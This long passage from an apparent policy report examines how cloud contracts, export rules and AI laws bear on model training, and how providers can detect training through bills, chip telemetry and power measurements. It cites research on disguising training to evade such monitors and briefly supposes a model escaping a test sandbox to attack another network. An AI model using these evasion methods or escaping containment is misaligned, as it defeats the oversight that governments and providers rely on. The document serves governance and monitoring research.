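The "Training Restriction" clause in Google's terms bars Google Cloud from training or fine-tuning any model on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction. Microsoft promises not to train generative foundation models on customer data unless the customer gives documented instructions. AWS reserves more freedom to use customers' content. For listed services, including Transcribe and Rekognition, it may use that content to improve the service unless customers opt out, though it promises not to use it to compete with their products. These terms reflect business customers' worry that a provider will learn from their confidential documents.

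The providers also influence training through their promises to defend customers against copyright claims. AWS won't defend a customer against a claim over a model's output if the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. Google withdraws its protection if the customer lacked the rights to the data it used to retrain the model. Microsoft also requires customers to have sufficient rights to that data, and to leave the product's content filters and other safety systems on. These terms make careless training more expensive but don't forbid anyone to train a model. A provider could use the same technique to encourage safety testing, by offering some valuable protection only to customers who had done the tests.

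### Training a synthetic voice

Of the three providers' rules, Microsoft's rules for synthetic voices come closest to regulating how a customer builds a model. They apply when a customer uses Microsoft's speech services to offer voice features to people outside its organisation. Microsoft requires new recordings, limits people to copying their own voices, and requires each person to record a statement consenting to the training, using Microsoft's wording. Microsoft can then compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the training recordings. If they don't match, somebody may be trying to clone another person's voice.

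After training, people may use the voice model only within the feature they made it for. The right to withdraw a voice is practical because each model contains only one person's voice, so the customer can delete that model.

Microsoft's voice-cloning rules make the speaker's consent a condition for training and include a way to check it. They work because Microsoft hosts the service and because the main danger, impersonation, is easy to define. Whether two recordings come from the same speaker has a yes-or-no answer, at least in principle. No comparable recording could show that a biology model is safe. The consent procedure does not apply if somebody downloads an open-weight voice model and trains it on a rented Azure machine, although cloning a person's voice without permission might still break the general rule against violating other people's rights.

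### Harmful data for safety training

Under the "limited exception" in its code of conduct, Microsoft lets customers collect, generate and classify otherwise banned content for three purposes: to train and evaluate safety systems for their own use, to test Microsoft's generative AI within the company's rules for security testing, and to fine-tune models that prevent customers from generating banned content. Customers may use any resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting.

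Microsoft's code would not need an exception allowing harmful training data for safety systems unless its ordinary rules prohibited some harmful training data. This suggests that a customer who uploads examples of pathogen design to a hosted fine-tuning service breaks the code before the model produces any output.

The same thousand dangerous questions can train a model to refuse or to help, depending on whether they are paired with refusals or correct answers. Microsoft distinguishes these two kinds of training by purpose, so to check a customer's stated purpose it would need to look at the answers or test the finished model.

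The wording may also be too narrow for some safety research. Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to be as dangerous as they can make it, to learn what an attacker could achieve. This may not count as training a safety system, and the exception for testing covers only Microsoft's own generative AI services. The researchers also couldn't publish the harmful outputs. Anyone drafting a broader rule on dangerous training would face the same problem, because safety researchers sometimes have to train a dangerous model to measure the danger.

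### The ban on mining

Section 1.25 of the AWS Service Terms forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency on any AWS service or to let their own users do it. Microsoft's acceptable use policy, which covers all its online services, has the same ban. Mining keeps the records of Bitcoin and some other digital currencies secure. Computers compete by running the same short calculation on one number after another until one of them gets a result below a set target, and the winner receives new coins.

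The bans on cryptocurrency mining differ from nearly every other term in the contracts because they apply to bare rented machines and prohibit a type of computation regardless of the result. Mining is legal in many countries and a mined coin isn't harmful in itself, but the provider can enforce the ban without showing that the customer broke a law, hurt anyone or meant to.

Neither company gives a reason for the ban in these terms. AWS separately forbids mining with its free offers, and says it may charge offenders its standard rates or suspend them. Charging standard rates makes sense if AWS is concerned about people turning free computing into money, but that concern doesn't explain section 1.25, which also applies to customers who pay in full.

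Theft is probably one reason providers ban cryptocurrency mining. Mining turns computing directly into money, so it is an obvious use for a hijacked account or one opened with a stolen card. Honest customers have much less reason to mine, because renting the machines often costs more than the coins are worth. A provider that sees mining therefore has good reason to suspect that the miner won't be the one paying for it. A flat ban lets the provider act without first finding out whether the account holder is responsible.

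Mining is also fairly easy to recognise. According to the AWS security blog, the company's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, checks records of network traffic and the log of commands sent to the customer's AWS account for suspicious activity. It also checks whether a machine has looked up the internet addresses of known mining sites. If the customer turns on a further feature, GuardDuty installs a small program that monitors what is running on the machine and raises an alert when it finds mining software.

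The first three methods don't require anyone to look inside the machine. Miners commonly work in pools, which split the guessing and the rewards, so their machines have to keep contacting the pool. But GuardDuty mainly helps customers discover intruders. A tenant who mined on purpose would have no reason to install the monitoring program, and could disguise the traffic by sending it through another server.

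### How far mining is a precedent

The mining bans undermine two arguments a hyperscaler might make against a training clause. The first is that a company renting out general-purpose machines should stay neutral about lawful work done on them. AWS and Microsoft already depart from that principle by banning mining. The second is that a provider shouldn't ban what it can't reliably see. AWS advertises that its own operators cannot get into a tenant's machine, yet it bans mining there. A rule can be useful even if the provider catches only some offenders, because honest customers will mostly obey it and the provider has clear grounds to act against those it catches.

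The comparison is much weaker for deciding who has broken the rule. An engineer who saw the program could tell in minutes whether a machine was mining, but deciding whether a model is dangerous requires a judgement about what people could do with it or what it might do by itself. The developer may not know until training is over. Providers may be able to recognise large training runs from outside, but the danger depends on the data and on what the tenant plans to do with the model.

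A provider could give a rule on training some of the simplicity of a mining ban by basing it on size, which can be measured. For example, it could require tenants to report any run above a certain amount of training compute. But that rule would miss a small fine-tuned biology model.

Mistakes would also do far more harm than they do with mining. If AWS overlooks a miner, somebody loses money, but if it overlooks a model that helps to start an epidemic, suspending the account afterwards achieves very little. Wrongly interrupting a frontier training run could waste weeks of work on tens of thousands of chips, compared with the modest loss from wrongly stopping a miner's machine.

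Banning mining probably also cost providers little revenue, if few honest customers wanted to do it. But AI developers are among a hyperscaler's most valuable customers. No provider would ban training outright, so a clause would have to set conditions on it. Microsoft's voice rules are a better model for such a clause than the mining bans, but they depend on Microsoft hosting the service, whereas a customer who rents accelerators runs the training itself.

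## How export controls and AI laws enter through the duty to obey the law

A provider doesn't need its own clause on training if a law already restricts it. All three hyperscalers forbid illegal use of every service they sell, including rented accelerators. If a new law banned some kind of training, that training would also breach their contracts from the day the law took effect, with no change to the terms.

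### From a law to a suspended account

If a government made it a crime to train a very large model without a permit, a tenant who did so on rented AWS chips would breach the Acceptable Use Policy's ban on illegal activity. The tenant would probably also breach its duty under the Customer Agreement to keep its content lawful. AWS could then suspend the account without waiting for a conviction, because breach is a standard ground for suspension.

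The duty to obey the law works well for laws that prohibit something, but much less well for laws that require a developer to write a document or send a report. A company that fails to publish a legally required safety plan has broken the law, but its training run is still legal, and the failure did not happen on the provider's machines. AWS could argue that a developer who ignores its legal duties is using the cloud illegally, but the developer could reasonably reply that nothing it did with the cloud was against the law.

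Export controls mostly require the company that ships the chips or runs the data centre to get a licence. If that company goes ahead without one, it breaks the law and the government can fine it, even though its customer may have done nothing wrong. A provider that lacks a required licence therefore has to turn the customer away to protect itself, whatever its contract says. A contractual ban on illegal use gives the provider a weaker incentive, because it permits the provider to act but doesn't oblige it to, and outsiders generally can't make a provider such as AWS enforce its own Acceptable Use Policy.

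Ordinary criminal law already covers some training. The US statute on biological weapons makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. A cloud customer who fine-tuned a model to help make such a weapon might be guilty of an attempt before handling any biological agent, if a court considered the training a substantial step towards the crime. But the statute excludes peaceful research, so it probably wouldn't apply to somebody who trained the same model out of curiosity. Another federal statute forbids distributing information on how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. It probably wouldn't cover somebody who put the model's weights online with a warning.

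### Guidance on training for weapons and military intelligence

Export controls come closest to a legal rule about training itself. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, explained how they apply in its two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025). The statement interprets existing "catch-all" controls and creates no new rule. These controls can require a licence for almost any item or service if the supplier knows that it will contribute to certain military purposes.

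The guidance concerns training for companies and other parties headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A licence may be necessary when somebody knows that the resulting model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance lists three activities that can trigger the requirement:

- supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, who will use them for this training
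- putting chips that a cloud provider already has to this use, which counts as a transfer even if the chips never move
- providing any support or service, as a "U.S. person", that may assist the training

The last of these matters most to an American hyperscaler. It applies to the company's conduct whether or not a chip crosses a border, so it could cover renting out machines in Virginia.

"Knowledge" is broader here than in everyday speech. It includes "an awareness of a high probability", according to *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. BIS also forbids exporters to "self-blind", or avoid asking questions so that they can later plead ignorance. A provider that rented thousands of accelerators to a Chinese missile laboratory could not defend itself by saying it never asked what the model was for.

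Another law firm's analysis, Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, argues that the guidance put cloud providers on notice about customers from these countries, which might let BIS treat a provider as having known about a violation. That seems right where there are other warning signs, but a general warning that some Chinese customers may be training military models doesn't make it highly probable that any particular customer is doing so.

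BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that train such models on the Entity List, a blacklist of parties that Americans generally need a licence to supply. It can list a company that has broken no export rule. For a foreign cloud provider that depends on American chips, being listed could be worse than a fine.

The guidance does little about dangerous models trained for parties headquartered outside embargoed countries, such as a biology model that a terrorist group in Ohio fine-tunes for its own use.

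### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent the best American chips even when they couldn't buy them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its export regulations do not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

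A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap considerably. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Singapore subsidiary of such a parent counts too. The rule still doesn't treat renting as an export.

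Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains details that make the rule harder to avoid. A provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work between neighbouring buildings, because the threshold applies across "linked data centers" that share resources and balance their workloads. If a data centre obtains its chips for permitted customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

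The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million TPP corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training rarely reaches peak speed. Assuming 40% of peak, the chips would do 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second and need nearly eight months to pretrain the 100-billion-weight model described earlier, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 20 seconds. The rule therefore makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model at a single site without a licence, but it hardly restricts fine-tuning.

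The November rule goes further than the 2025 guidance because it doesn't require anyone to know what a model is for. A data centre has to establish where its customers' parent companies are and how much computing they use, which is much easier than judging a model's military value. The rule applies to running models as well as training them. BIS reasons that this much computing could train or run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. (The rule's term for AI is "super intelligence", following an executive order.)

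The rule makes one exception based on what the customer computes, for commercial recommender systems such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. These also need many chips, but BIS considers them less of a threat. To rely on the exemption, a data centre operator will need some idea of what its customer is computing, even if it can't see what the machines are running.

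BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Chinese companies face a stricter standard for owning certain chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set a presumption of denial for exports to companies from the listed countries, even to their offices and data centres elsewhere. For chips that may go to China under that rule, the application must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The US government can therefore make customer checks a condition of a chip sale without a separate law on cloud computing.

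It is less clear how the November rule applies to data centres in the United States. BIS refers to "overseas" data centres in its summary but to data centres "wherever located" in its explanation. But a licence is needed only for an export, a reexport or an "in-country" transfer, which the export regulations define as a transfer within a foreign country. A chip that stays in Virginia seems to involve none of these. A Chinese company might therefore still rent large amounts of computing in the United States without a licence under this rule, although the 2025 guidance would apply if the provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

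The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. AWS can use this exemption for a data centre in Singapore, but the limits on serving Chinese customers still apply there.

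Finally, the rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of chips and of the weights of some very large models. Without it, a company that trains a frontier model in the United States faces one fewer obstacle to copying the weights abroad.

### The proposal to identify customers

The Commerce Department had earlier tried to regulate cloud providers directly. On 29 January 2024 it proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and require foreign resellers of their services to do the same. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. In practice they would have had to ask every customer a few questions to find out who was foreign.

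The proposal would also have required providers to report to the Commerce Department, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. This duty would not have stopped a training run, but the government would have known about it. The department could also have restricted or prohibited accounts held by particular foreigners or opened from particular countries.

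The proposal's identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers renting American servers. Its training reports came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023. That order set a provisional reporting threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster in a single data centre.

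Biden's order had a separate reporting scheme for developers, with a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This was a rare attempt to set a threshold according to how dangerous the subject is. It would have covered some large biology models far too small to count as frontier models, although a short fine-tuning run would add very little to a model's total operations.

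Trump revoked Order 14110, which had called for the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the proposal. The revocation did not affect Order 13984, which had called for the identity checks, but there is little sign that the checks have taken effect. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act that would allow providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to report. Companies would have less need of that permission if reporting were already mandatory.

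The November export rule brings back some customer checks. It requires data centres to investigate whether anyone from Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The 2024 proposal would have covered customers from every foreign country. Neither measure would make a provider report an American company's training run.

### The Remote Access Security Act

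On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over cloud computing. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not regard cloud services as exports at the time, and that the bill would let it regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences and impose penalties.

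The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. This would include using a chip in Virginia from Beijing, so the bill would cover the case that the November rule seems to miss. The definition includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", a lower standard than knowledge.

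The bill would not itself forbid anyone to rent chips or train a model. BIS would still have to write rules, and it could extend controls to remote access only after a finding that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A training rule based on the bill could be broad, or it could be narrow and, for instance, require licences only for large runs by Chinese companies.

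Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. After the House vote, the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it on 30 July as still moving through Congress. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

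The November rule makes the bill less urgent because it uses BIS's existing powers to restrict much overseas renting. But that rule depends on shipments and transfers of chips, while the bill would let BIS regulate the use of a chip directly, wherever the chip is.

### The EU AI Act

The EU, California and New York put duties on model developers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough indication that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

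Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

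A tenant who fine-tunes someone else's model usually stays outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, the tenant normally takes on a developer's duties for the modified model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 300,000 times the compute of the small fine-tuning run described earlier, which took 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

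The Act doesn't require a cloud company to check a tenant's training run merely because it rents out the machines. It defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. So Google has duties for Gemini, but not for a model that a tenant trains on Google's chips. A separate article requires suppliers of tools and services for "high-risk" systems to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and help they will give. That category mainly covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the article is meant to help the maker comply with the Act, not to have suppliers police the maker.

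### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" concerning AI systems or models before they reach the market. A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 2(8) exempts the tests a company runs on a frontier model before releasing it.

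Suppose a company tests an unreleased model's hacking skills in what it believes is a sealed environment, and the model gets out and breaks into another company's network. The company could argue that this was testing before release, which the Act explicitly excludes. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

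The main reply is that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", and a stranger's network is part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit that definition well.

A better argument for applying the Act before release comes from its duties for the largest models. A developer has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training has finished. Lawmakers would probably not have written this duty if the Act never applied before release. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout that life.

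The two readings are easiest to reconcile when the developer releases the model. The developer must then evaluate it and reduce its risks, and can't excuse a failure to do so by saying the work should have happened before release. The exemption is much harder to get around if the developer never puts the model on the market. A company could train a very dangerous model on rented accelerators, keep it for internal research and have a respectable argument that the Act never applied.

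### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, and the law applies to a developer once it has started training a model that it intends to take past the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

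The most important duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, and how they protect the weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law can matter even if a model never goes on sale.

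Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish basic information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but they don't need a safety framework. This gap is significant because a company can have a lot of money without much revenue. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, which a new company could raise from investors.

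New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects, after amendments that the governor negotiated when signing it in December 2025. It will require large developers to publish their safety practices and to report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't yet add to a tenant's legal duties.

Neither state requires a cloud company to check on customers who train models. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

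### Which tenants the laws reach

The table compares the rules in force in December 2026 with New York's, which starts in January.

| Rule | When it applies | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons and military-intelligence controls | The supplier knows of the purpose; no compute threshold | Chip suppliers, data centres and US persons, including cloud companies | A licence |
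| US remote access rule | More than 12 million TPP for companies from Macau or embargoed countries | Chip suppliers and data centres | A licence |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | The developer | A published safety framework and reports |
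| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer | Published safety practices and incident reports |

Only the two export rules can make it illegal to supply computing for a training run, and even they allow it with a licence. Whether they apply depends on who the tenant is or works for. The other three rules apply to developers of any nationality, but they require safeguards and reports and don't prohibit anyone from training a model.

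Whether a hypothetical tenant breaks the ban on illegal use by pretraining an untested frontier model on rented accelerators therefore depends on facts that have little to do with the model's danger. If the tenant is Chinese and the data centre is in Malaysia, the data centre probably needs a licence. If the tenant is a large American company, California law requires it to have a safety framework, but failing to publish one probably isn't an illegal use of AWS. If the tenant is a new company with little revenue, it may not have to test the model until it wants to sell in Europe. Putting a frontier model on the EU market without the required evaluation would be illegal, so a tenant who did this by serving the model from a hyperscaler's machines would break the ban, but only months after the training had finished.

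The tenant who fine-tunes a biology model to help make a pathogen uses far less compute than any of the thresholds. Criminal law may apply because this tenant wants a weapon, and export controls apply if the provider knows that the work is for a weapons programme in an embargoed country. The same is true of the tenant who uses a hosted fine-tuning service. The fourth tenant, who asks a hosted model for malware, doesn't train anything, so only ordinary computer crime laws are relevant.

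If someone in Ohio trained the same pathogen model out of curiosity, none of these rules would clearly make the training illegal, so the ban on illegal use would give the provider no grounds to act.

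## What a cloud provider can see and stop during training

A rule against dangerous training would do little if the provider couldn't detect violations. A provider that rents out accelerators doesn't normally read the customer's code, data or weights. Because it handles billing, power and the network, however, it can learn roughly who is computing, how much, and often whether they are training a model, though almost nothing about what the model will be able to do.

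### Identity, bills and hardware readings

Heim and colleagues compare the kinds of information a provider could use, including how easily a customer could falsify each. Customers can fake much of what they say about themselves, such as names and addresses, but billing records, which show what hardware they rented and for how long, are very hard to fake.

A provider can measure a cluster's power use and the traffic between its machines, and sometimes how busy each chip and its memory are. Six commercial providers told researchers in 2023 and 2024 that they often collect such readings to improve their services. A tenant can distort the readings by changing how its program runs, but this will probably slow the program down.

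Providers can most easily check identity properly for their largest customers, because there are few of them. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on a company and its ultimate owners. Such a report costs little compared with a contract for thousands of chips, but no provider would buy one for a customer renting a single machine for a weekend.

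A customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network is probably training a large model. The provider's hardware readings can support or weaken that guess. In a large training run, the chips stay steadily busy and exchange data in regular patterns, while little data goes to or from the internet. The provider could also ask the customer what it is running and compare the answer with the readings.

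Labels are another source of information about what a customer is doing. Under section 1.21 of its Service Terms of 11 May 2026, AWS doesn't count the names and tags that customers give their machines as "Your Content". The contract's protections for that content therefore wouldn't cover a machine name such as "virus-finetune", though a careful attacker would avoid one so revealing.

### Two training runs by the numbers

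Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The simplest version needs little more than the bill:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the program achieves. The provider knows the other three quantities, so utilisation is the only one it has to measure or assume. Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an Nvidia H100), and achieves 40% utilisation:

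10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Another tenant rents eight of the same chips for 48 hours:

8 × 172,800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

| | Large run | Small run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 8 |
| Duration | 90 days | 48 hours |
| Chip-hours | 21.6 million | 384 |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | $43 million | $768 |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

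No provider could overlook the large run, because hosting it would mean setting aside a good part of a data centre, probably after months of negotiation. The run is about the size of the one that produced Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The same formula gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama run too, about three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

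The small run needs only one ordinary eight-chip machine, and a busy cloud has many jobs of that size or smaller. On a shared computing cluster described in *OmniPilot* (2026), requests for a single H100 or A100, an older Nvidia chip, made up 81% of demand. The cluster's records covered 500,000 jobs and included how busy the hardware was and how each job ended, but not which model it ran. Only 903 of them could be identified as likely uses of vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

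A provider cannot tell from either total whether the model is dangerous. The large run might produce a model that generates cartoons. The small run uses about 90 times the compute of the short fine-tuning run described at the start of this report. That is more than enough to adapt an open-weight biology model to help make a pathogen or to teach a chatbot a shop's returns policy, and the bill would be the same for either.

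The formula gives a ceiling for any single model, since a tenant may divide its rented time among several. A tenant might also spread one large run over several providers so that no single total looks remarkable. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend watching the rate of computation as well as the total, because each provider would still see thousands of chips working at once. (They estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula above, about 38,000 would do, so a provider looking for such runs should set its cut-off lower.)

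Measuring electricity might seem a good way to avoid guessing the utilisation, but it works poorly against somebody who wants to hide computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power use as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter shows only the total draw. The energy each operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values and where in the chip they are stored, all of which the person running the program can change. Many operations that each use little energy can therefore draw the same power as a few that use more. From measurements on A100s, the researchers calculated that in the worst case a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they define capacity by the number format the operator declares,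 and hidden work can use a shorter format that the chip processes faster. They also built a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9%.

A cloud provider is better placed than the outside inspector these researchers have in mind, because it knows how many chips it rented out. But it has difficulty finding out how much of the rented time went into a particular model.

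### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues cite earlier research that could distinguish AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Newer experiments have been more accurate, though mostly on single chips or in simulation.

The strongest evidence from a working cloud comes from *LLMPrism*, a paper that Huawei's cloud engineers helped write. They wanted to find out why training jobs were slowing down on a platform whose tenants keep their set-ups private. The network's switches already recorded which chips exchanged data, when and how much. The paper's software uses these records to group chips that communicate, since chips in separate training jobs don't need to. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines and looks for the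 burst of traffic at the end of each training step, when the chips combine their corrections to the weights.

The software identified 19 training jobs from one minute of records from 2,880 chips, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the jobs with the teams that ran them. On a job with 1,024 chips, it reconstructed the timing of the training to within 0.3%. Huawei has used the software in production since October 2024, so at least one provider can follow its tenants' training step by step without seeing their data. But the platform was built for training, so the software didn't have to distinguish training from other heavy computing. It also relies on switches' records of traffic between machines, and these wouldn't include the corrections exchanged in the eight-chip run, because its chips would all be in one machine.

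Readings from chips could help a provider tell whether smaller jobs involve training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia chips at one-second intervals. Their 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip covered training, inference, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier made from many simple decision trees separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. At that rate, checking 10,000 jobs that involve no training would produce about 300 false alarms. A provider could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

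The classifier did much worse on some kinds of disguised training that it hadn't been trained to recognise, catching between 43% and 87% of the hardest cases. Disguise slows training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and hiding that difference means running more slowly. The result also depends on accurate readings, which is a more basic problem for clouds. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant doesn't control the machine's underlying software, but a tenant renting a bare machine may control the operating system and could falsify what it reports.

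A sensor on the power cable avoids this problem, and the cable belongs to the provider. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the weights, a step that mostly moves data around in memory. They then tried four ways of disguising training. A strengthened classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% once they added a rule that looked for the dip.

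A provider could also ask a tenant what it will run and check that it runs nothing else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 while it was idle or running a finished model, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of training, disguised or not. The monitor found all 188 periods of training hidden among the declared work, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work alone. At that rate, a provider monitoring 10,000 chips separately would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

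The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If the tenant trains a model while the provider is recording the permitted work, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. An unintended gap in the recordings can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson used idle periods to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the recordings that defined normal work. This set the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 periods of hidden training. Testing the alarm on known training would expose that fault, but not every corrupted recording.

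One power meter for the whole building might be enough to detect a large training run. Thousands of chips that train a model together switch between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a building and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods, but they still detected 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to get an equally good model.

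These results come from simulated power data, and the pattern might be harder to detect in a real building. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the meter detects a rhythm in power use, not training itself, so a company running a finished model on a large batch of documents could trigger it. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand could flatten the rhythm, and an operator might install them just to protect the grid.

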